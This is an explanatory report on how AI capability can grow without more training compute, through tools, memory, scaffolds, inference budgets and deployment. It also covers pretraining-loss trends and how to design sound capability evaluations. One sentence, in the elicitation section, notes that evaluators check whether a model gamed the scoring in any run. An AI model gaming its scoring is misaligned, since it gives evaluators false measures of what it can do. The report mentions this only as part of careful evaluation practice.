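# Measuring AI capability growth beyond training scale: tools, memory, scaffolding, inference compute and deployment

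## The model and the system built around it

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed until somebody trains the network again. The trained network only takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, run a program or recall yesterday's conversation by itself. Developers therefore surround it with ordinary software that does these things, and most of the AI that people use is this combination. Here, "model" means the trained network alone, with its weights fixed, and "system" means the model together with its surrounding software, tools, memory and computing budget.

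People often measure AI progress by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to set a model's weights. But a developer can leave the weights alone and improve the rest of the system so that it completes tasks it used to fail. Measuring that growth requires recording quantities other than training compute.

### One bug fix, step by step

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix a TypeError, a common kind of Python crash, in a file called main.py.

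The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls, manages its context and determines when to stop. It acts before the model does, by assembling a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a prompt that contains instructions written for the particular model, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without approval, and the current folder, followed by the user's request. The model receives this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An inference call is one pass through the model, from input tokens to output tokens.

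The model's first reply contains a short remark and a tool call, a structured request to run a command that prints main.py. A tool is an outside program the model can call, such as a search engine, a browser or, here, the command line. The scaffold runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and calls the model again. In its second reply, the model locates the error on line 42 and requests an edit to fix it, which the scaffold applies. In its third, the model requests a run of the project's tests. The scaffold includes the whole history in each call because the model retains nothing between calls.

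The test output is long, and the prompt now comes close to the context window, the most tokens a model can handle in one call. The scaffold therefore compacts the history by having a model summarise it and replacing it with the summary. The full transcript may still be on disk, but it is no longer in the model's prompt. If the summary keeps the decision about line 42 but drops the test output, the model no longer has the details of the failure it is supposed to repair. Summarising afresh from the full transcript at every step would avoid some of this loss, but Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that each summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Their estimate is for an 800,000-token history and a 100,000-token summary at the rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

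Another scaffold would have handled the same moment differently. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of coding agents and found approaches to compaction ranging from none to Cline's, in which the model can decide when to compact. All five harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compact their context, but they store their sessions in four or five different ways. We therefore learn little from a model's name about which system somebody ran.

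Suppose the scaffold also offers persistent memory, which is information that a system stores in one session and can use in later ones without any change to the weights. Before finishing, the model records in a file that the tests in this repository fail unless a certain database is running. When a different bug comes in the next week, the scaffold makes this note available to the new session, and the system doesn't spend an hour working out why the tests fail. Compaction is easy to mistake for memory because both involve writing things down. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, distinguishes them by whether they carry information beyond the session. Compaction shrinks what is in the window, while memory moves information out of the window so that it survives.

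Runs usually end when the model replies without a tool call. The scaffold takes that reply as the final answer and returns control to the user. A run can also end when it reaches a limit on turns, time or tokens. The agent in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) stops after a set number of turns or thirty minutes, whichever comes first. Evaluators often set a token budget, and the scaffold stops the system once it has used that many tokens on a task. If the tests on main.py still fail when the budget runs out, the evaluator records a failure, even if another 50,000 tokens would have been enough.

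### Counting the computation

Inference compute is the computation spent while a system works on a task, usually counted in tokens or dollars. It is easy to miscount because a log may give either the size of the largest prompt or the total across all calls. In one run logged by He, an agent reads eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each and writes a comparison. The agent makes five inference calls, with prompts of 1,058, 166,043, 168,242, 332,821 and 335,279 tokens. The articles make up about 96% of the final context. The largest prompt is about 335,000 tokens, but the five prompts total about 1,003,000 because each call resends what came before. Providers can reuse their earlier work on the unchanged opening of a prompt, which is why Codex, as Bolin explains, generally appends to its prompt rather than editing it. The bill can therefore be well below what a million tokens would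 suggest.

If the agent is limited to 500,000 input tokens in total, it completes three calls (335,343 tokens), and the fourth would exceed the limit. By then it has fetched all eight articles, taken notes on four and written no comparison. With a limit of 1.1 million, it finishes. The same weights and scaffold would therefore score zero on this task under the lower limit and might get full marks under the higher one.

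### What belongs to training

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes this as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and sees most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this second stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in mathematical reasoning and software work.

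Some of a model's ability to use tools and reason at length comes from training. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe how developers increasingly train planning, tool use, checking and error recovery into the weights, where earlier systems left much of this to the scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that reasoning training allows models to think for longer. Training choices therefore affect how much a model can later gain from a larger token budget.

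The scaffold also depends on the model. According to *Inside the Scaffold*, when Codex compacts its context mid-task, it puts the initial context back in the position that matches the model's training. An evaluator who puts a different model into that scaffold may see performance drop in a way that neither the model nor the scaffold explains alone.

There is some reason to doubt that training could eventually make scaffolds unnecessary. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports training a network without a scaffold to match the performance of a same-sized network inside one. A substantial gap remained on nested-parenthesis problems and the puzzle game Sokoban, particularly on problems unlike those in the training data. These controlled experiments used toy problems and models trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence about the largest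 commercial models.

For record-keeping, the workable rule is to classify changes by whether they alter the model's weights. Those that do, including reinforcement learning with tools, count as training, and the rest count as changes to the system. Two people can apply this rule to the same product and get the same answer, although it doesn't establish which part was responsible for a good result.

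### Four common measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The score mostly reflects the model when the tasks are short factual questions, but it reflects the whole system when they are jobs like the bug fix. Once the best systems solve nearly every task, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. For a text of $N$ tokens it is the average

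$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Losses are comparable only on the same text: OpenAI's published series, as Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note, uses a fixed dataset from the company's own code.

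Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. It measures task difficulty. METR, which introduced the measure, warns against reading it as the time an AI can work on its own on its reference page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) also lists this misreading first among the method's limitations.

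A capability index gives each model one score by statistically combining its results on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses 41 benchmarks and infers how difficult each is relative to the others from the results of models tested on several of them. This allows comparisons between models even over periods long enough for any single benchmark to saturate.

### Elicitation

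All of these measures except pretraining loss depend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. At METR, for example, staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run the model on a separate, larger test set, with six independent runs per task and about a thousand runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the token budget was sufficient and whether the model gamed the scoring in any run. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

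The same model scores lower when testers put less effort into the setup. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one simple scaffold throughout and presents its results as a conservative lower bound for that reason. This makes trends hard to interpret. If a team tests a model in March and again in September with a better scaffold, the higher score may mean that the system improved, or that the March test missed something the model could already do with tools available at the time. Guidance on this is still uneven. The best-practice document from the international measurement network NAAIMES (2026) places tests of agents outside its scope and refers readers elsewhere for questions such as scaffold design.

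### Five routes of growth

In 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* sorted improvements made after a model's initial training into tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data. Some of these involve further training of the weights, most clearly when better data is used for fine-tuning. The list changes if it includes only improvements that leave the weights fixed and adds what happens once an organisation is using the system.

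| Route | What might change in the bug-fixing system | What a record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can call a debugger as well as the command line | The tools on offer and the calls to each |
| Persistent memory | Notes from earlier sessions reach the prompt | The size of the store and the sessions behind it |
| Scaffold | The program reruns the tests before it accepts an answer | The scaffold's version and settings |
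| Inference compute | The budget rises from 500,000 to 1.1 million tokens | Tokens and dollars per attempt, and the limit |
| Deployment | The team sends the system 500 bugs a month, up from 50 | The share of work, the review time and the outcomes |

The routes overlap. An experimenter who adds a debugger also adds inference compute, because the debugger's output goes into the prompt and the run uses more tokens. Notes from memory take up space in the context window and may trigger compaction earlier. Comparing only the scores before and after such a change can show that the system improved, but not why.

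### Capability, use and effect

Deployment differs from the other four routes because it doesn't have to make the system any better at fixing a bug. Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions. Use is who runs the system, how often and on what tasks. Effect is what results from that use. Uplift, the usual measure of effect, is the change in what people or organisations achieve when they have an AI system compared with when they don't.

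Suppose a firm's system fixes 60% of the bugs it receives. Each fix saves an engineer an hour, and each attempt takes twenty minutes to review, whether or not it works. In January the firm sends the system 50 bugs. It fixes 30, for a net saving of about 13 hours. By June the firm sends 500. If the success rate holds, the net saving is about 133 hours, ten times as much, though the system's capability has not changed. But the extra bugs may well be the harder ones that engineers used to keep for themselves. If the success rate on this mix is 30%, the fixes save 150 hours but the reviews take 167, so using the system loses the firm about 17 hours.

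A capability score would not have shown either outcome. METR similarly cautions that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They suit someone with little prior context, such as a new hire, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR found AI performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic rather than algorithmic.

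## What training compute and pretraining loss show and miss

Training compute and pretraining loss are attractive measures of AI progress because, unlike benchmark scores, they do not depend on the scaffold, the token budget or the effort that testers put into elicitation. A developer can also calculate compute before training starts and measure loss on any fixed text. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published enough data to examine how well loss tracks progress.

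### The case for tracking training scale

For an ordinary language model, the number of operations in pretraining is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Researchers have found that loss falls quite predictably as this number grows. The formulas that describe the relation are called scaling laws, and a simple version is

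$$L(C)=E+a\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is training compute and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate $E$, $a$ and $\alpha$ from a series of smaller training runs that use the same method and data.

Suppose, using invented values, that $E$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the loss is 1.00 at 10²⁴ operations. The loss is then 0.897 at 10²⁵, 0.815 at 10²⁶ and 0.751 at 10²⁷. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and the loss keeps falling, but each reduction is about a fifth smaller than the last. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

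Researchers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is partly why Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises OpenAI's figures, which put loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means, $e^{-L}$) of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The differences look small, but they accompanied very large changes in what the models could do.

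A scaling law predicts a model's loss but not which abilities will come with it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Overfeed.news reports that Pachocki now expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. His forecast is based on a short history at one company.

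### OpenAI's loss record and the break in 2026

The record OpenAI published in November 2026 covers 13 models. Cotra and Denain plotted the models' losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines with a breakpoint in February 2026, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

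Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, loss should fall by less each time, as in the example above. On that invented curve, starting from a loss of 0.90, compute must grow 1.8-fold for loss to fall by 0.022 and about 140-fold for it to fall by 0.156. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year. So either OpenAI's methods and data improved a great deal, or several years of progress happened at once.

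*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous gw, argues that progress did arrive at once. It says OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity together. gw cites Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, though doesn't claim it is definitely true, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The explanation is at least compatible with the size of the jump. Two years of postponed growth at fivefold a year amount to a factor of 25, and two years of unused improvements in method could supply much of the rest.

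If the 2026 slope continued, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. If the fast fall came mostly from a backlog, the next few models should have higher losses than that trend predicts, because the backlog would run out.

The loss measurement is also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out text. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 0.015, about two thirds of the yearly fall in loss before 2026. Testing every model on the same text cancels some of this error, but tokens from the same file are not independent, so the effective sample can be much smaller than the token count.

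OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published series may not correct for this. If one tokenizer divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.90, the total loss is 225. If another tokenizer divides the passage into 225 tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, the total is still 225, but the average rises to 1.00. This apparent deterioration is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Dividing the total by the number of characters removes the problem, giving 0.225 in both cases.

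The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact, though the blog's author doubts it. If the newer tokenizer produces longer tokens, switching to it without correcting for the change could have hidden progress in 2024 and flattened the early part of the graph, but it would not by itself produce the fall in 2026.

More data could resolve much of this. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training operations instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI's use of more compute would explain their losses. If they lay well below it, better methods or data would have to explain the difference. An outside analyst would also want the loss per character, the size of the held-out set and the date each training run ended, since release can come months later.

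### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan replied to OpenAI on December 4, 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

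Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but barely changed the loss. The figures in the table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The scores use Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica gives the same scores for GPT-4o and o3.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
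|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, which is more than a year's progress at the pre-2026 rate, but it scores 12 points lower on the index.

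Epoch AI's public index rose about 11 points in 11 months, from 147.06 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.55 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. At that rate, the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 would equal nearly two years of progress at the frontier. This conversion is rough because the scales differ. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with few results connecting them to the public data, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

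Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, and over the longer run loss and capability have both improved, but at different times. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its public index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, as in the two years before. OpenAI's loss hardly moved between April 2024 and early 2026. It then began to fall quickly, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index shows a matching change in trend.

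Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a preliminary note that Techkoll describes. They think models differ in how good the base model is and in how effectively it uses additional output tokens. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so improving either raises the score. If OpenAI improved mainly its models' use of tokens in 2024 and 2025 and mainly its base models in 2026, the index could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped. One could test this hypothesis by scoring the same models under a small, fixed token budget. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should follow the loss more closely.

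nostalgebraist, writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, points out that the acceleration of 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's index scores sped up by a similar factor of about two only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each break marks the time when that company scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning. The data for a single company are sparse, but this would explain why neither company's acceleration needed a break in its loss.

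Kaplan's other objection about measurement is that a developer can change the loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. For example, adding more code to the training data should lower the loss on held-out code, even if the model becomes no better at anything else. This would matter more if companies adopted limits based on loss, as Pachocki proposes, because they would then have a reason to care about the number itself.

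### Three gaps

The evidence above covers several ways a system can improve without a matching change in training compute or loss. Separating them helps because tracking each one requires different records.

| Source of improvement | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency: better pretraining methods or data | No change | Falls | Rises |
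| Reinforcement learning | Rises | Little or no change | Rises |
| Gains after training: tools, memory, scaffold, inference compute | No change | No change | Rises if the test allows them |

**Algorithmic efficiency** means getting a better model from the same compute. On the invented curve above, a method six times as efficient gives a loss of 0.832 at 10²⁵ operations, compared with 0.897 for the old method. Someone who recorded only compute would see no difference. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the personal view of Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR researcher, who prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

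*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which supplied the method behind the Epoch index, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations to reach this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. A fixed compute threshold, like those in some laws, would therefore correspond to a higher level of capability each year.

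A more controlled experiment, reported in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), gives a much smaller number. They trained models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses are not comparable when the training data differ. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data accounted for a 12.0-fold gain in efficiency and better recipes for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

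Several things could explain why this is so far below sixfold. The experiment covers only public pretraining methods, while an estimate based on capability scores may also include gains from reinforcement learning. Scale could matter too, since 10¹⁹ operations is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. An efficiency estimate therefore needs to state the scale at which it applies, and compounding one yearly figure over many years is risky.

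Reinforcement learning is part of training compute, but for a time it was such a small part that increasing it barely changed the total. Epoch AI gives a rough example of a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. Tripling the later training would raise the total by only 2%, from $202 million to $206 million. Yet with the techniques that appeared around September 2024, this was at least as useful as tripling the pretraining. Epoch estimates that a model with the same $2 million of later training could now match the original's performance with only $20 million of pretraining.

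This is probably why GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Epoch did not expect this to last. By one estimate, developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, which would take it from $2 million to $200 million in eight months. Reinforcement learning would then be as large as pretraining and make up a noticeable share of total compute, so a record should list the two separately. It should also state whether the total includes preliminary experiments, or the compute used for a larger model that generated training data for a smaller one.

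**Gains after training** don't show up in training compute or pretraining loss, and Kaplan's examples don't demonstrate them. GPT-4o and o3 have different weights, as do the three Sonnet models, so the differences in their scores are mainly examples of the reinforcement-learning gap. To demonstrate a gain after training, an evaluator has to keep the weights fixed and change something else, such as the token budget. In the literature-review example, the same model fails with 500,000 tokens and finishes with 1.1 million.

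Historical trends can't separate these two gaps very well. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, larger inference budgets and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months of each other. OpenAI reports that reasoning in text doesn't lower a model's perplexity, so past loss data can't show how much each one contributed.

Epoch did find one measure without an acceleration, an index it built from the programming benchmark WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such constrained conditions. The result could also mean that much of the acceleration elsewhere depended on tools and larger budgets. Running the same models on the same tasks with and without those resources would show how much each factor contributes.

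## Choosing what to measure and designing the comparison

Before any run, an evaluator measuring capability growth after training has to decide what the score should describe, what to hold constant and how many attempts to make. Deciding after seeing the scores makes it too easy to keep whichever setup gave the hoped-for result.

### Three targets

A score can describe the model in a fixed, simple scaffold, the best system anyone can build with the model, or the system as customers use it.

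Testing models with a fixed scaffold shows whether one set of weights does better than another when everything around them stays the same. ReAct, one of METR's default scaffolds, is a simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Fixed-scaffold results are fairly easy to reproduce, but they can understate what a model can do, and the scaffold may suit one model better than another.

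The best available system matters more for questions about risk, because a developer who releases a model can't choose the scaffolds other people will put around it. It is also the most expensive target to measure. Any result is a lower bound, since somebody may later build a better scaffold. A comparison between two models is fair only if the evaluator put similar effort into each.

Testing the system as customers use it shows what people get today for a given price. The evaluator accepts the vendor's default settings and must retest whenever the vendor updates the product. Epoch AI considers leading products such as Claude Code necessary for assessing frontier capabilities, but warns that using them makes results harder to reproduce.

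Sometimes the choice of target makes little difference. In February 2026 METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed METR's default scaffolds in time-horizon measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for Opus 4.5 on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A team that switched from the first setup to the second between tests would record 9.5 percentage points of growth with no change in the weights. The opposite switch could hide real progress. The remedy is to keep a separate series of results for each target and, when a setup has to change, to run the old and new versions on the same model to measure the jump.

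Even with a fixed scaffold, a benchmark measures the model only if the scaffold leaves the relevant decisions to it. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents download trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave those decisions to the model and checked the submitted records against the correct ones, the averages for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. The two lowest-scoring models never submitted a usable set of records, so their zeros don't show how well they would have handled the faults. As an easy first test, any evaluator can run a script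 without a model through the scaffold.

### One factor at a time, or several together

The simplest design changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. It can mislead when two changes help each other. Suppose a team gives the bug-fixing system a debugger and a larger token budget, and tests all four combinations (the numbers are invented):

| Success rate | 500,000 tokens | 1.1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
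| Command line only | 40% | 45% |
| Command line and debugger | 42% | 55% |

Changing one factor at a time from the starting point adds 2 points for the debugger and 5 for the budget, which suggests 47% for both together. The actual figure is 55%. The other 8 points come from using both, perhaps because the debugger's output uses up the smaller budget before the system can act on it. The team needs the full grid to see this, because adding the factors in sequence credits those 8 points to whichever comes second, making the budget appear to be worth 13 points or the debugger 10.

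A full grid, which tests every combination of settings, grows quickly as factors are added. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, so 100 tasks with five attempts at each would take 16,000 runs. A sensible compromise is to cross the factors that probably interact and change the others one at a time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues regard two models in two scaffolds as the smallest valid design for separating the effects of models from those of scaffolds.

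Everything except what is being tested has to stay the same: the tasks, the grader, the tool versions, the token budget, the time limits and the hardware. The model can also change unexpectedly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers replaced the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that resellers could serve differently compressed versions of one model under the same name. It also describes an update to OpenAI's interface that broke several scaffolds by removing a single setting.

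The task set can shrink unintentionally. Epoch AI notes that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A system that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved. Comparisons between two systems should therefore use only the tasks that both ran.

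### Hardware limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports how much hardware alone can affect results. The company ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting shut down the agent's working environment as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the loosest had no limit.

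The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest one. As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. As the limit was raised further and then removed, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4. The agents could now use approaches that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which works under a generous limit but runs out of memory under a tight one. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

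The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic recommends specifying a guaranteed allocation for each task and a higher limit at which the environment is shut down, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It also advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

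### How many tasks and attempts

Suppose a system attempts 100 tasks once each and solves half of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. If another system attempts a different 100 tasks of the same kind, the difference between the scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{5^2+5^2}$, or about 7 points. Two equally good systems would differ by 10 points or more roughly one time in six, so a 10-point gap could easily be noise.

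Giving both systems the same tasks usually helps, because an unusually hard set then hurts both. Suppose system A solves 50 tasks and system B solves 60, with these overlaps:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 | 5 |
| A fails | 15 | 35 |

The systems disagree on 20 tasks. If $b$ and $c$ are the two disagreement counts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{20-1}\approx 0.044.$$

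The 10-point gap is now more than twice its standard error. A sign test, which uses only the tasks where the systems disagree, gives a similar result. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time. But if the systems disagreed on 50 tasks, with B ahead by 30 to 20, the standard error would be 7 points again, so pairing would not have reduced it.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce only part of the error in a score. Suppose a system always solves 30 of 100 tasks, never solves another 30, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 40. Its score on these tasks varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and averaging five attempts per task reduces this to 1.4. But if the evaluator wants to know how the system would do on other tasks of the same kind, the choice of these 100 adds a standard error of 3.9 points, which repeats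 don't reduce. Five attempts at each task therefore reduce the total standard error only from 5.0 points to 4.1. Using the same 500 attempts on 500 different tasks would reduce it to 2.2. Repeats are most useful when the evaluator has no more tasks or wants to know how consistent the system is.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, and ran the whole benchmark ten times for each combination. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero. That setting should in theory make the model choose the same tokens every time, but rounding and the way servers group requests still cause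 small differences.

In one case, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and fixed the bug. Longer tasks give such differences more room to grow. Context compaction, which neither scaffold in the study used, could add further variation.

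The number of complete benchmark runs that each system needs is roughly

$$m\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures cover only run-to-run noise on a fixed set of tasks. The US standards agency NIST has shown, on 22 models and three benchmarks, how a single statistical model can estimate the difficulty of each task and separate several sources of variation at once.

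In small studies, the effect of a scaffold can be hard to separate from variation between runs. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks out of 15. When the researchers reran another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in an unchanged setup, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks turned from failures into successes. None of the comparisons between a model's best and worst scaffolds was statistically significant, and the researchers present them only as estimates. The same scaffold came last for all three models, which makes a real effect more plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

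### Reliability

Two systems that both solve half their attempts can be very different to work with. Evaluators therefore report two other numbers besides the average. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a task that the system solves with probability $p$, these are

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=p^k.$$

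The evaluator calculates them for each task and then averages. Using the average success rate in the formulas gives the wrong answer, as two systems with the same average show:

| | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 30 tasks, never solves 30, even chance on 40 | 50% | 68.8% | 31.3% |
| Even chance on all 100 tasks | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |

The second system is better if a program can easily check the answers and pick one that works, but the first is better if nobody will check. Pass@k counts a success whether or not anyone could recognise it, so it overstates what a user would get on tasks with no automatic test.

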